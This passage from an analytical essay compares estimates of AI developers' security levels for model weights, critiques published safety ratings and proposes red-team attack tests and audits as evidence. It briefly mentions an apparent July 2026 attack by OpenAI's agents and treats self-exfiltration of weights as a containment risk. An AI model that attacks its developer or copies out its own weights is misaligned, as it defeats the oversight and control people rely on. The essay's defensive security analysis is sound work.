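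Her remark that some companies were starting on SL4 is compatible with that claim, because a company can adopt individual SL4 measures while it still lacks some from SL3. Anthropic does this with its allowlist of programs. Bearman also counts Anthropic's cap on outbound data as progress towards SL4, although the cap operates in the network rather than in hardware.

Some estimates also group very different companies together. "Most labs" could include both Google and a startup that still stores weights on laptops. An industry-wide estimate of SL3 is therefore weak evidence about any particular developer.

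None of the estimates puts any developer as a whole at SL4. Even the most favourable one is one level below the SL4 that Hobbhahn demanded and two below the SL5 that others wanted. One level is a big step, because an OC4 attacker has ten times the people and money of an OC3 attacker.

These matching estimates shouldn't be counted as independent measurements, because the field is small and its members talk to each other. Ladish, for example, had discussed the subject with RAND's authors, who influenced his thinking a lot. All the dated estimates of developers' current level were also made before the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents and the security work that followed, so they could now be too high or too low for OpenAI.

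### A developer that could be at SL2 or SL3

The remaining disagreement is about what a level measures. Suppose that SL3 is a checklist of 20 measures and that a developer has 18 of them, including dedicated machines, background checks, decoys for intruders and tests by elite outsiders. It lacks the other two because engineers can still read the weights directly with a colleague's approval, and 1,000 people are eligible to request it, far above RAND's caps. Suppose also that the defences stop 97 percent of attempts by crime syndicates but only 80 percent of attempts by an employee with access.

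| How the level is judged | Result for this developer | Level |
|---|---|---|
| By the share of SL3 measures in place | 18 of 20 | "Broadly" SL3 |
| By RAND's benchmark, which requires every measure | Two missing | SL2 |
| By RAND's definition, that the system can "likely" stop syndicates and insiders | Stops 97 and 80 percent | SL3, narrowly |
| By Dean's definition, a 95 percent chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights in under two months | Passes for syndicates, fails for insiders | SL2 |

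Each of these verdicts is defensible. RAND did not give a number for "likely", but 80 percent is a natural reading, and a 20 percent chance of success still falls within the lowest score in its table of attacks. Dean's definition sets a much stricter probability threshold but covers a shorter period than the several months RAND allows an OC3 attacker.

The two definitions based on stopping an attack also leave out how many insiders there are. If one eligible employee in 1,000 attempts a theft in a given year, the chance that the developer loses its weights that year is

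$$1 - (1 - 0.001 \times 0.2)^{1000} \approx 18\%$$

With 50 eligible employees, it would be about 1 percent. A single attempt is just as likely to succeed in both cases, so the developer would be at the same level under either definition. RAND's checklist does reflect the difference, because it limits how many people have access.

SL2 seems the better label for this developer, because protection against insiders is a key goal of SL3. The example resembles Anthropic, whose ASL-3 standard does not cover insiders with access. Bearman's SL3 label therefore probably describes Anthropic's defences against outside criminals fairly but overstates its defences against insiders.

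### What the independent ratings score

Published ratings of AI companies don't establish which security level the companies have reached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, uses a panel of seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. But the institute writes that it "cannot assess" practices such as spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

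The nearest indicator covers how companies' published frameworks address risk, including the risk of theft. For their frameworks overall, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. The panel credited Google DeepMind for soundly mapping dangerous abilities to RAND security levels. This credit was for the plan, so Google could earn it without having any of the recommended security in place.

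In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work or have worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent. Several criteria cover "containment", meaning protection against theft and self-exfiltration. For describing containment measures, Amazon's framework scored 74 percent, Microsoft's 49, Anthropic's and OpenAI's 40 each, Meta's 10, and xAI's 0.

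These numbers mostly reflect how much a company has written down. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on its security infrastructure and names specific encryption standards. Anthropic's policy earned credit for its detailed list of ASL-2 measures, but it gave only general aims for the stronger ASL-3. The evaluation covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

The ranking is different for how clearly each framework states the security a model needs. Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 75 percent on this, while OpenAI scored 10 percent. Meta can therefore look strong when judged by its targets but weak when judged by its measures. The highest score, 90 percent, went to the Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped write.

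Two other criteria come closer to measuring whether the security works. Amazon scored highest on proof that the measures are good enough, with 50 percent, because it verifies some of its measures with formal methods. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for third-party checks, and each scored 25 percent on that criterion.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong security and sparse documentation can score below a weaker company that documents more. They also check only whether a framework includes a commitment, without judging its quality. Amazon's score of 74 percent is therefore not evidence that it comes closer than Anthropic to protecting its weights at SL4.

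### Evidence that would establish a level

RAND's classes of attacker are specific enough to design a test around. To test for SL3, a developer could hire ten experienced professionals to spend several months trying to steal its weights with a budget of $1 million, and run a second exercise in which the attacker starts with an engineer's account and access rights. It could publish the attackers' resources, their initial access and whether they got the weights, without revealing the flaws they found.

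One failed attack would prove little. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A developer would need 14 failed attempts in a row to be reasonably confident that $p$ is below 20 percent, because $0.8^{14}$ is about 4 percent. It would need 59 to meet Dean's standard, which requires $p$ to be below 5 percent. At $1 million each, the attempts would cost $14 million or $59 million, which a large developer can afford. At SL4, 14 attempts with full OC4 budgets would cost $140 million, and the same number at SL5 would cost $14 billion.

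Testers who can read the source code learn far more from each attempt than this count reflects, so a convincing test could cost much less. If a team with an OC3 budget gets the weights out even once, the developer can hardly claim to meet SL3 until it has closed that route and similar ones.

An independent audit could establish facts that an attack might miss, such as how many people can access the weights, how many copies exist and which systems are exempt from the rules. The auditor would have to publish its conclusions, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, even if much of the evidence stayed secret. The Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers limit the independence of model testers, and a security auditor chosen and paid by the developer would have the same problem.

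For SL4 and SL5, the best evidence would come from test attacks by government agencies, like the regular ones that Nevo proposed. An agency would probably classify most of the details, but it could still publish which level a developer had met, for which data centres and when. The date matters because a system that passed in 2026 could fail the same test a year later, as attacks get cheaper.
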